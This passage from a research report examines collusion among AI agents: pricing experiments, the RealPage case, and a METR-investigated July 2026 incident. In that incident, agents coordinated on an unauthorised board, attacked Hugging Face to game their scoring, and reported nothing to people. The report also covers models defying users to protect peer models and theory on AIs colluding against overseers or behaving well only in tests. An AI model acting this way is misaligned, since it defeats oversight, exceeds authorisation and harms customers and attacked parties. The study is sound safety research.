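where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Because the products differ, a seller that undercuts its rival wins many of the customers but not all of them. Competition therefore leaves the price at about 1.47 instead of driving it down to cost, and each seller earns 0.223 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each.

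Calvano and his co-authors measured collusion by where the sellers' average profit, π, falls between these benchmarks:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π_N is the profit at the Nash benchmark and π_M is the monopoly profit. Sellers who each earn 0.28 score about 0.5. The index can fall below zero when prices are very low or so high that customers leave.

The sellers in the 2020 study used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last period. After every period it adjusts one estimate. In the version that Keppo and colleagues used, the rule is

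new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for next period)

The algorithm often picks prices at random at first, then relies more and more on its table. The algorithms settled above the competitive price without being told to collude. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and the punishment faded over the next several periods. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the test and found that the rival's cut was 1.3 times as large as the initial cut, and that the algorithm that cut first lost money.

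### High prices from bad learning

A pricing algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never find that a lower price is more profitable, so a high price does not prove that the threat of punishment is deterring price cuts. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin raised this objection in 2023, and Lee describes the question as still in dispute.

Tran and Yu simulated a market in which two traders know what an asset is worth and would like to place large orders, but large orders move the price against both of them. They would earn more together if each held back. Q-learning traders did so, going 86 per cent of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would choose. But when one was made to trade more aggressively, it profited and the other did not react. Traders that cared only about current profit, and so could not be deterred by future punishment, held back even more. The traders held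 back because random orders from others had made some aggressive orders look bad, and the algorithm had stopped trying them. The effect disappeared when the algorithm also learned from orders it could have placed but did not.

Other algorithms mostly end up competing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were in the competitive region. One exception was a pairing of two sellers using UCB, an algorithm that tries whichever price could still plausibly turn out best. They stayed close to the highest price the market allowed.

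Learning is also slow. Pairs of algorithms that had to learn from their own profits needed between 100,000 and ten million periods to settle. For a shop that changes its price once a day, 100,000 periods would take more than 270 years. The 2020 study showed that software can learn to punish price cuts without being instructed to, but few firms could wait that long for it to learn.

### Language models that need no training

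In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it past prices, but did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the text repeated that long-run profit was the goal, the agents earned close to the monopoly profit. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, they charged less, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also restarted some markets from an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, which suggests that reasoning about price wars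 helped keep the price up. The 2026 version of their paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

### Which differences between agents lower prices

Keppo and colleagues found the 22 per cent price rise with two patient agents, and the 10 per cent rise with a patient and an impatient one, in this same market. The monopoly price is only about 31 per cent above the competitive price. By the demand formula above, two sellers who both charge 1.80, roughly the price after a 22 per cent rise, capture about 90 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. The unequal pair captured about half. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60, so the impatient agent earned roughly 13 per cent more than the patient one. In theory, too, the least patient member of a cartel gets the largest share.

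Prices were only 7 per cent above the competitive level when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices. In a typical run, the agent without this information stayed at 1.60 whatever its rival did. The rival first tried to lead the price upward, got no response, and settled at 1.55.

Bichler and colleagues also found that collusion depends on what the agents see. Language models that saw both sellers' past prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high, even though the cheaper seller took the whole market. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and revised a range of prices only periodically moved towards the competitive price when they competed against each other. A firm can therefore make collusion more or less likely by how it sets up its agent, even if it never considers collusion.

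The effect of adding sellers is harder to interpret because Keppo and colleagues compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, but competition among five sellers would push the price lower. The last column of the table corrects for this with the same demand formula.

| Patient agents | Average price | Above the competitive price for two sellers | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
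|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The figure for the five agents is the lowest of their final prices, which had not settled after 1,000 periods. So collusion among five was unstable, but it had not vanished, although the 3 per cent suggests it had. In Huck and colleagues' experiments with students, groups of four or five that did not communicate never colluded. The three agents' price of 2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. It is also a round number and twice the cost, so the agents may have reached the monopoly price by luck.

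When paired, the larger and smaller versions of one model colluded almost as well as two identical agents, but they took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for the identical agents. A language model paired with a Q-learning algorithm did not settle within 1,000 periods. Their prices ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the algorithm had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if the algorithm was still learning.

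Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with another model, GPT-5-mini, and concluded that differences between agents again weakened collusion. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price, and a patient and an impatient agent charged 2.00, which is 36 per cent above it. But the monopoly price is 1.93, and at 2.31 the sellers lose so many customers that they capture only about 14 per cent of the possible gain in profit. The unequal pair captured about 96 per cent. Judged by profit, the unequal pair colluded better, although there were only five runs of each condition.

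### Four vendors' models in one market

Competing firms may buy their pricing agents from different vendors. Lee put four sellers in the market and drew their models from four vendors, testing 11 combinations with 20 runs each. He used each vendor's cheapest model with its reasoning turned down as far as possible. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Average profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
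|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

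Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the profit index and unmixed ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall was clearest in the market with one model of each kind, but even this is not statistically significant in Lee's main test once he corrects for making seven comparisons.

Which models were selling mattered more than how varied they were. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped changing, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. GPT sellers kept adjusting their prices, which prevented nearly every market they joined from settling. Four GPT sellers drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers were worse off than under a cartel, while the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Low profit can therefore be a sign of bad pricing that doesn't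 benefit customers.

Gemini was the price leader and earned the least of the three colluding models. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small gap left Gemini with a profit index of 0.59 and DeepSeek with 0.87. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their prices in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time.

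Sellers had a large incentive to cheat. Lee calculated that a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. But stable prices don't show what would have happened to a seller that tried this.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu designed a test to find out. It works as follows:

1. Stop a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers still to come.
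2. In the copy, replace one seller's price with a lower one for a single period. If both were charging 1.81, for example, the cheat charges 1.63.
3. Let the original and the copy continue, and compare them.

If the rival also drops to 1.63 in the next period of the copy, it has matched the cut in full, a response of 1. A response alone doesn't prove punishment, because a seller that cares only about this period's profit would also lower its price, by between 0.29 and 0.44 for each 1 of the cheat's cut. To count as punishment, the response must be larger than that and make the cheating unprofitable. The test correctly identified agents that the researchers had told to punish.

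The table gives the results for some of the pricing agents. The price index runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price.

| Agents | Price index | Rival's response | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning algorithms | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model without extra training | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, without extra training | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |
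| Small model trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Small model trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small model trained against a rival that often cheats | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

Of nine pricing models without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues report stronger collusion for the same model, but Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions and used only one of the two instruction texts.

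Many of the other high prices apparently came from the models settling on particular numbers instead of working out what buyers would pay. Multiplying every amount of money by ten should change nothing important about a market, but it moved the price index in six of seven cases.

The agents' writing also did not show what they would do. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. This is consistent with the result that planted thoughts about price wars raise prices, since an agent can avoid cutting its price because it expects a price war and still do nothing when its rival cuts.

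Cartels that look identical can be very different, as the small models in the last two rows show. Both pairs charged about 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about 50 per cent more than they would have by competing. The model trained against a rival that copied its prices had learned that cutting leads to lower prices for both, so it never cut. It had also never faced a cut, so it had not learned to respond to one. Under the demand formula, a seller in that pair that cut its price from 2.00 to 1.80 would earn 26 per cent more for as long as its rival did not respond.

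The model trained against a rival that often cheated had learned to match price cuts because doing so was profitable. When it played against a copy of itself, this matching made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. Even this enforcement was weak, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

None of the language models learned by itself to start a price war, although a war would have stopped the rival's cheating and recovered the profit lost in fighting it. Training can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes tries, and these models tried a war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learning algorithms, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience. When the researchers inserted price wars into the training, the language models learned them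 but used them mostly in the situations where they had practised.

What could break the group up depends on whether its members punish cheating. If punishment keeps prices high, a seller that sees a chance to cheat also has a reason not to, and its choice depends on how patient it is and how long the others would take to detect the cheating. If habit keeps prices high, the seller is missing profit it could take without penalty. A more capable model, an instruction to experiment or a large order from a buyer could then lead it to cut its price, and the other sellers would do nothing to make it stop.

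Habit can also make a group more durable in some ways. A group that keeps prices high out of habit needs no patience or monitoring, and it does not start price wars by mistake. It may also survive a cheat, because the others may go on charging the high price while the cheat takes a larger share, much as Gemini did with DeepSeek. In that case, cheating at first mostly changes who gets the gain and does little for customers.

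The forced cuts lasted only one period, so the test could miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. Tran and Yu also trained only models that are tiny by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, and they warn that their results do not rule out collusion by language models.

### Written bans and outside enforcement

Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. In three of four conditions, prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, barely above cost. A seller at that price earns about a tenth of what it would under ordinary competition, so the agents did far more than the instruction required. In the fourth, where the agents had unequal data, the price was 1.44, close to the competitive level. Each condition was again run only five times, and two impatient GPT-5-mini agents had already charged 1.05 without that instruction.

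Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, got a very different result. Their agents chose how much of more than one product to sell, and tended to divide the market so that each seller specialised. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The researchers then added outside software that monitored the market's public results and applied penalties from a published list when it detected signs of coordination. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of 90 runs to 5.6 per cent.

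The choice of model does not fully explain the disagreement, because Lee lists GPT-5 Mini among the models in the second study too. The kind of collusion may explain more of it. An agent can avoid collusive prices by charging less, but two sellers with different costs may each have an honest reason to specialise, which makes it harder for them to distinguish efficient specialisation from market division. Although the outside software did not rely on the agents to make that judgement, it needed someone who could see the market's results and impose penalties. In the experiment, the researchers supplied both the results and the penalties.

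Instructions can also help agents collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model reviewed the complete records of two pricing agents and rewrote their shared instructions. After three rounds, total profit had not risen significantly, but prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The new instructions also worked in markets that the reviewing model had not encountered. The model was not asked to design a cartel, but it had access to both agents' records and could guide them both.

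### What agents do when they can talk

The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment colluded far more when they could exchange messages. The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that gave 13 language models, most of them released in 2025, a similar opportunity. Each auction had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds, and the price of each trade was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents could send each other private messages. The only goal they were given was to maximise profit.

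All the models used the messages to coordinate at least sometimes. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns winning and complained when another seller's aggressive prices hurt the rest. Another language model, o3, rated each game for evidence of illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

The messages also helped agents cheat. In one game, a seller organised a price floor with the other sellers while making private deals with buyers. In games where sellers could not message one another, some arranged trades with a buyer at prices below those of rival sellers. The published excerpts contain many proposals and appeals to stay firm, but no specific threat against a seller that undercuts. Cooper and Kühn found that such threats were important for people. Tran and Yu also found no threats when they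 let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period. Between 79 and 84 per cent of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader responded when another deviated.

The auction results warrant caution because the scores depend on one model's reading of the logs, and that model, o3, was also among those tested. The prompt told agents that they were purely execution algorithms and that other systems handled risk checks, which may have made them less careful about the law.

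### Protecting other models, and the problem of artificial scenarios

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all the models tested sometimes acted against users' instructions to protect another model. They did this more for models that had cooperated with them, but they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative.

This would be a different source of cohesion from any in cartel theory, since no one offered the models a share of a gain. But a scenario that sets an instruction against another model's survival can show only that the behaviour is possible, not how often the conflict arises in ordinary work or whether a model would give up one of its own goals to help another model. A model may also respond to cues in an artificial story that a real task would lack.

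The pricing experiments are artificial in other ways. Each agent's instructions tell it how patient to be, and its profit is only a number it is shown. Demand is usually stable, no outsider can enter, and no manager questions price increases. Language models have also read textbook accounts of such markets, so Keppo and colleagues leave open whether their agents reasoned their way to high prices or recalled them. Some of these simplifications, especially the absence of entrants, probably make collusion look too easy. Others may prevent collusion that would otherwise occur, because most of the agents had short memories, no tools and no way to communicate except by changing a price.

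## Deployed systems and recorded incidents of AI agents acting together

Unlike the pricing experiments, petrol stations have real customers, changing demand and managers who can overrule the software. German stations must also report every price change to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used German data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017.

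### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists inferred it from how stations set their prices. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these shifts came around the time the software became widely available, as one would expect if the software caused them.

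A station might buy the software because its local market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison of margins before and after. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions in one town. This works only if the brand changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time.

Adoption did not raise margins at stations without a local rival. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that margins in areas with two stations rose only if both adopted. In another early version, they put the increase at 28 per cent, which would be about 2 cents a litre for stations earning 8 cents.

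The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better demand predictions alone should also have helped stations without a rival. One possible reason is that when both stations adopt the software, each can quickly match the other's price cuts, so neither has much to gain from cutting first. A station that adopts alone can still profit by undercutting its slower rival.

Margins started rising only about a year after both stations had adopted the pricing software, a delay that speed alone does not explain. The programs may have needed that long to learn to keep prices up, or managers may have needed time to trust the programs. The data cannot show which explanation is right because they include prices but not how the software set them.

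Rivals that buy from one supplier may also coordinate through it, as Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's economists, discuss in an article with the same title. A study that infers adoption from prices cannot show whether two neighbouring stations had the same supplier, but in the American rental market the supplier is known.

### Landlords who shared a supplier

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it, and they added six property managers to the case the following January. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out three ways in which the landlords allegedly coordinated:

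- they supplied private data on applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors
- they used a common pricing model, with special rules that tended to push rents up
- they discussed pricing strategies and market trends at meetings that RealPage organised

The data served much the same purpose as the sales figures that cement producers sent to their trade association. The common model could align rents even if no program discovered collusion for itself or learned to punish a price cut. A landlord could still deviate by rejecting the recommended rent.

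The settlement generally bars RealPage from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

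Year-old leases would not show whether a rival cut its rents last month, so they are of little use for detecting a landlord who undercuts a cartel. But competing landlords can still use the same model. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department how the proposed settlement would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules.

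RealPage must also help the government pursue the landlords that have not settled, so the company at the center of the alleged cartel may become a witness against its own customers. In July 2026 the property manager Willow Bridge became the fifth defendant, counting RealPage, to agree to settlement terms with the Justice Department, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*.

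In separate lawsuits brought by renters, a court in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that payments will reflect estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the market. These estimates are used to divide the money and are not a court's finding.

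The renters are still suing RealPage and the other defendants that have not settled. The dismissal covers only the defendants that settled, though Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled. Two days before the approval of the settlements, the judge said he would consider states' objections to a possible further settlement but would not let them join the talks (Beck, 2026, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

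Many landlords were also outside the alleged cartel. North Carolina's attorney general claimed that RealPage's customers used its software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas. Landlords outside the group could not have taken many of its tenants if their own buildings were nearly full, and new buildings take years to plan and build.

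### The incident of July 2026

The petrol stations and landlords owned or hired the software and kept the profit. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents formed a group without anyone asking them to. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

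Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. They still aimed for a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scoring worked.

Many of the other 500 did not take part because they were not on the board when the attack took place. The 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before it began give a better measure of cohesion. More than 90 per cent of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly.

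### Leaders, shared work and conflicts

One agent inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began to organise the others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so the group did not depend on one leader.

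The agents specialised, named owners for shared projects and let one another object to risky plans. When one project's owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The original owner later returned, thanked the new one and let it keep the project.

At other times, these arrangements failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. Another told everyone to wait, but somebody then overwrote its work, and it suspected a reckless or malicious agent. The group also had little protection against impostors. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted a way to prove their identity, but one agent acted on an order without checking who had sent it.

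These conflicts were about interference and unreliable partners rather than who would get the gain, so they resemble the problems of a badly run project more than cheating in a cartel.

Early on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. The group did not break up through internal conflict, so nobody can know how long it would have kept cooperating. After 13 July, another set of agents found the board and adopted the earlier group's way of proving identity, so at least one of that group's practices continued after many of its members had stopped.

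### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could make the agent that ran them fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget at first hesitated to end its run for the others' benefit, but agreed after they urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

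Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A third agent told it to honour its commitment, since it had nothing to lose and the result could help hundreds. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the others, and apparently decided to keep its promise.

Not every agent accepted the risk. The agent that had first proposed a particular kind of experiment prepared a more ambitious version, but removed it minutes before finishing its task because it had concluded that the likely benefit was too small to justify risking its own score.

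The agents' readiness to help therefore depended partly on what they expected to lose. However, self-interest does not fully explain why an agent helped when its run ended with the experiment, because it could not use the result. Several agents described such help as altruistic, and others may have been following what they took to be instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but investigating whether this explained their behaviour was outside METR's agreed scope.

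### One refusal and no reports to people

METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it entirely. Another avoided actions that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but still took part in other ways. More often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent's stated reasons for joining were that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

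The group could also restrain a member. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to private data, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent complied. The objecting agent's own discoveries appear to have started the attack, so it apparently refused only some kinds of misconduct.

METR searched the records for agents that considered alerting people and found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

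A company that confesses to a cartel knows whom to contact and what it will get in return, but the agents had no obvious reporting channel and no promised reward. They did not report to people unprompted, but they might have if they had been offered something in return.

### A prize that the agents did not have to divide

When one agent passed its test, the other agents' scores stayed the same, whereas in the running example an extra unit sold by one of the four sellers lowers the price for the others. A general method for getting a passing score could have helped all the agents, so they had little reason to compete over it.

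Contributing could also make sense for a selfish agent. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing alone, and gives that up by devoting all its time to the group. If its work raises the group's chance of finding a general method by 3 percentage points, and it can still use the method, its overall chance of passing goes up.

METR used an analysis program to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive. The program classified 97 as interested in the scoring system and 21 as wanting to help or repay other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, but the figures suggest that most agents expected to benefit from what the group might learn.

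The incident was a slightly better test of free riding. Each agent could have left the shared work to the others and used their findings, just as a country can benefit from other countries' pollution cuts without making its own. METR did not notice agents doing this, and explicit exchanges of favours were rare. But agents with impossible tasks had few better uses for their time, so they gave up much less by contributing than a country does by cutting pollution.

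One agent did consider keeping a discovery to itself until it had used it, partly because heavy use by the others might lead somebody to fix the weakness. If OpenAI had announced that only the ten best agents would pass, every agent would have had a similar reason to hide what it knew. The incident offers almost no evidence about how the group would have behaved in that case.

The agents were also unusually alike. About 95 per cent were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Their loyalty might have come from this shared origin, from similar tasks or from training to work together, but the incident does not show which of these mattered.

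### Limits of the investigation

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and warns that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The investigators could not question the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

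OpenAI set the period and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate. It could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

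The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, but METR also cites OpenAI's accounts of agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and of agents breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It notes reports of improvised boards in incidents involving other companies' agents as well.

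## How software agents differ from firms

Researchers were arguing about whether AI systems would unite against people years before the Hugging Face attack. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could use highly capable AI systems safely without trusting any one of them. Some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and any one critic could expose a deception. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his later adaptation of the argument, lists conditions that make collusion fragile:

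- many systems would have to take part, and a single defector could spoil the plan
- the systems have different histories and opposed objectives
- they can communicate only through limited channels
- each makes one decision at a time and sees little of what the others do
- they do not share knowledge of their situation

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary engineering reasons to build systems this way. He claims only that people can make collusion a losing strategy, not that every group of AI systems would break apart. Cartel theory supports much of his list. For example, a system that answers one question and keeps no memory cannot later punish another system for cheating.

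Adding critics helps much less if they tend to make the same decisions. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a deceptive plan. The chance that none of them reports it is about 11 per cent if they decide independently, but 80 per cent if they are copies that always make the same decision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin*. He expects that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with people. In his example, one AI secretly wants to make staples and designs a new technology, while another secretly wants to make paperclips and checks the design on people's behalf. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. The checker approves it because it can verify this commitment, which people can't do.

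*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion without relying on such exotic commitments. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the poor together, and rival colonial powers cooperated against the people they colonised. According to the post, this happens because the powerful negotiate with each other far more often than with the weak. People might make one AI a good offer, but the AIs would exchange many offers among themselves before people could improve it. A commenter objects that AIs with unrelated goals are also each other's rivals, and that any AIs that partly share human values would form a natural coalition around those values.

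Frequent talks make it easier to reach a deal, as the experiments with students showed, but they do not explain why a party would keep the deal once it could take more by breaking it. Colonial powers also fought one another over territory.

Drexler and Yudkowsky also have different systems in mind. Drexler's systems answer the questions they are given, with limited memory and knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky's pursue long-term goals and understand each other extremely well. The July 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to keep agents within Drexler's conditions, but the agents involved were too similar for it to show whether diversity would have stopped them from cooperating.

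### Reading another agent's code

A firm can only guess what its rivals will do, but a program could in principle read another program's code before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that reading code this way can support cooperation even if the parties meet only once.

Suppose each of the four price-setting sellers submits a program that charges 14 if the other three programs are identical to it, and otherwise charges 4. All four charge 14 and earn 25 each. If one seller submits a program that charges 13.99, the other three charge 4 and that seller earns nothing. No seller can gain by changing its program, which makes this a program equilibrium. The sellers need no patience, because the others respond before the cheat has earned anything.

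Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible division in which each party gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. So the agents would still have to agree on one of many possible divisions.

The rule in the example is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant comment in the code makes a program count as different. Researchers have since designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. Two of these can cooperate, although each seems to be waiting for the other's proof. Another design simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each sometimes cooperates without simulating the other, which ends the chain.

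A large language model is much harder to read because its behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers, called weights. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) therefore uses language models to judge what another agent's code will do, without a formal proof.

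Such judgements might not have to be very accurate. A seller earns nearly 100 if its cheating program escapes notice and nothing if the others recognise it. If the others never misjudge a loyal program, they can deter cheating by recognising three out of four cheating programs. But judging an agent's code helps little if the agent's conduct depends mostly on its weights.

An agent could also show one program and run another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, considered two players who can each always switch to a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently. They proved that reading each other's programs adds no new stable outcomes for these players, at least when neither randomises. Two price-setting sellers in this position would return to a price of 4.

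Testing the other agent does not solve the problem if that agent can recognise a test, because it can then behave well in every test and cheat when the stakes are real. Duclaux and colleagues note that people who evaluate AI systems face the same difficulty. In their experiments with eight short programs, cooperation generally increased as the programs learned more about each other. Those programs are far simpler than a language model, so the experiments do not show how much real agents could learn about each other.

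Agents could confirm which program is running only with hardware or a third party that they all trust. People own the hardware now, and a developer can inspect its own model's weights, while a rival agent usually cannot. *AGI Ruin* and *A Common-Sense Case* assume that the agents will eventually understand one another much better than people understand them. If people learned to read weights before the agents did, people could expose a secret agreement between agents or make the agents a verifiable offer of their own.

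### When the members are copies

Copies of one model might cooperate without inspecting each other. If four copies have identical information and goals, each can reason that the others will reach the same decision. Undercutting then gains nothing, because all four would do it. *A Common-Sense Case* extends this to different superintelligent systems. It argues that the best reasoners would converge on the same methods, so each could predict the others from its own thinking and join a conspiracy without communicating.

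This argument works only if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. An agent that takes the others' prices as given still earns more by charging 13.99, even if the others are exact copies of it. Agents that reason very well may also disagree about how to divide the gain, for example if two of them each want 60 per cent.

Copies of a model in different jobs also face different choices. If an operator rewards one copy for sales and another for reporting misconduct, the two have the same weights but no longer gain from the same actions. Whether they stay loyal to each other depends on how strongly each pursues its own reward and how much they share a goal from training.

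Similarity can also make a bloc collapse all at once, because an offer that persuades one copy to report the group would probably persuade the others too.

### Faster dealings and firmer promises

Software can respond to a price cut within seconds, which shortens the detection lag. This helps a bloc hold together if its members can see what the others did, but acting often on noisy information can make collusion harder.

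Agents can also keep exact records of who promised what. But many lose their memory when a task ends, so they have to store those records where other agents, and often people, can find them. In the July incident, investigators got far more detail from the agents' transcripts than most cartels leave behind.

Software might enforce a cartel agreement that courts will not. Suppose each of the four sellers deposits 75 with a program that returns the money only if everyone charges 14. A seller that undercuts the others gains about 75 but loses its deposit, so it ends up no better off, even if it places no value on future profits. A program can easily check a published price, but it would be hard to program it to detect whether a member had secretly helped an investigator. The scheme would also require the agents to control the money and the program to keep running where people could not change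 it.

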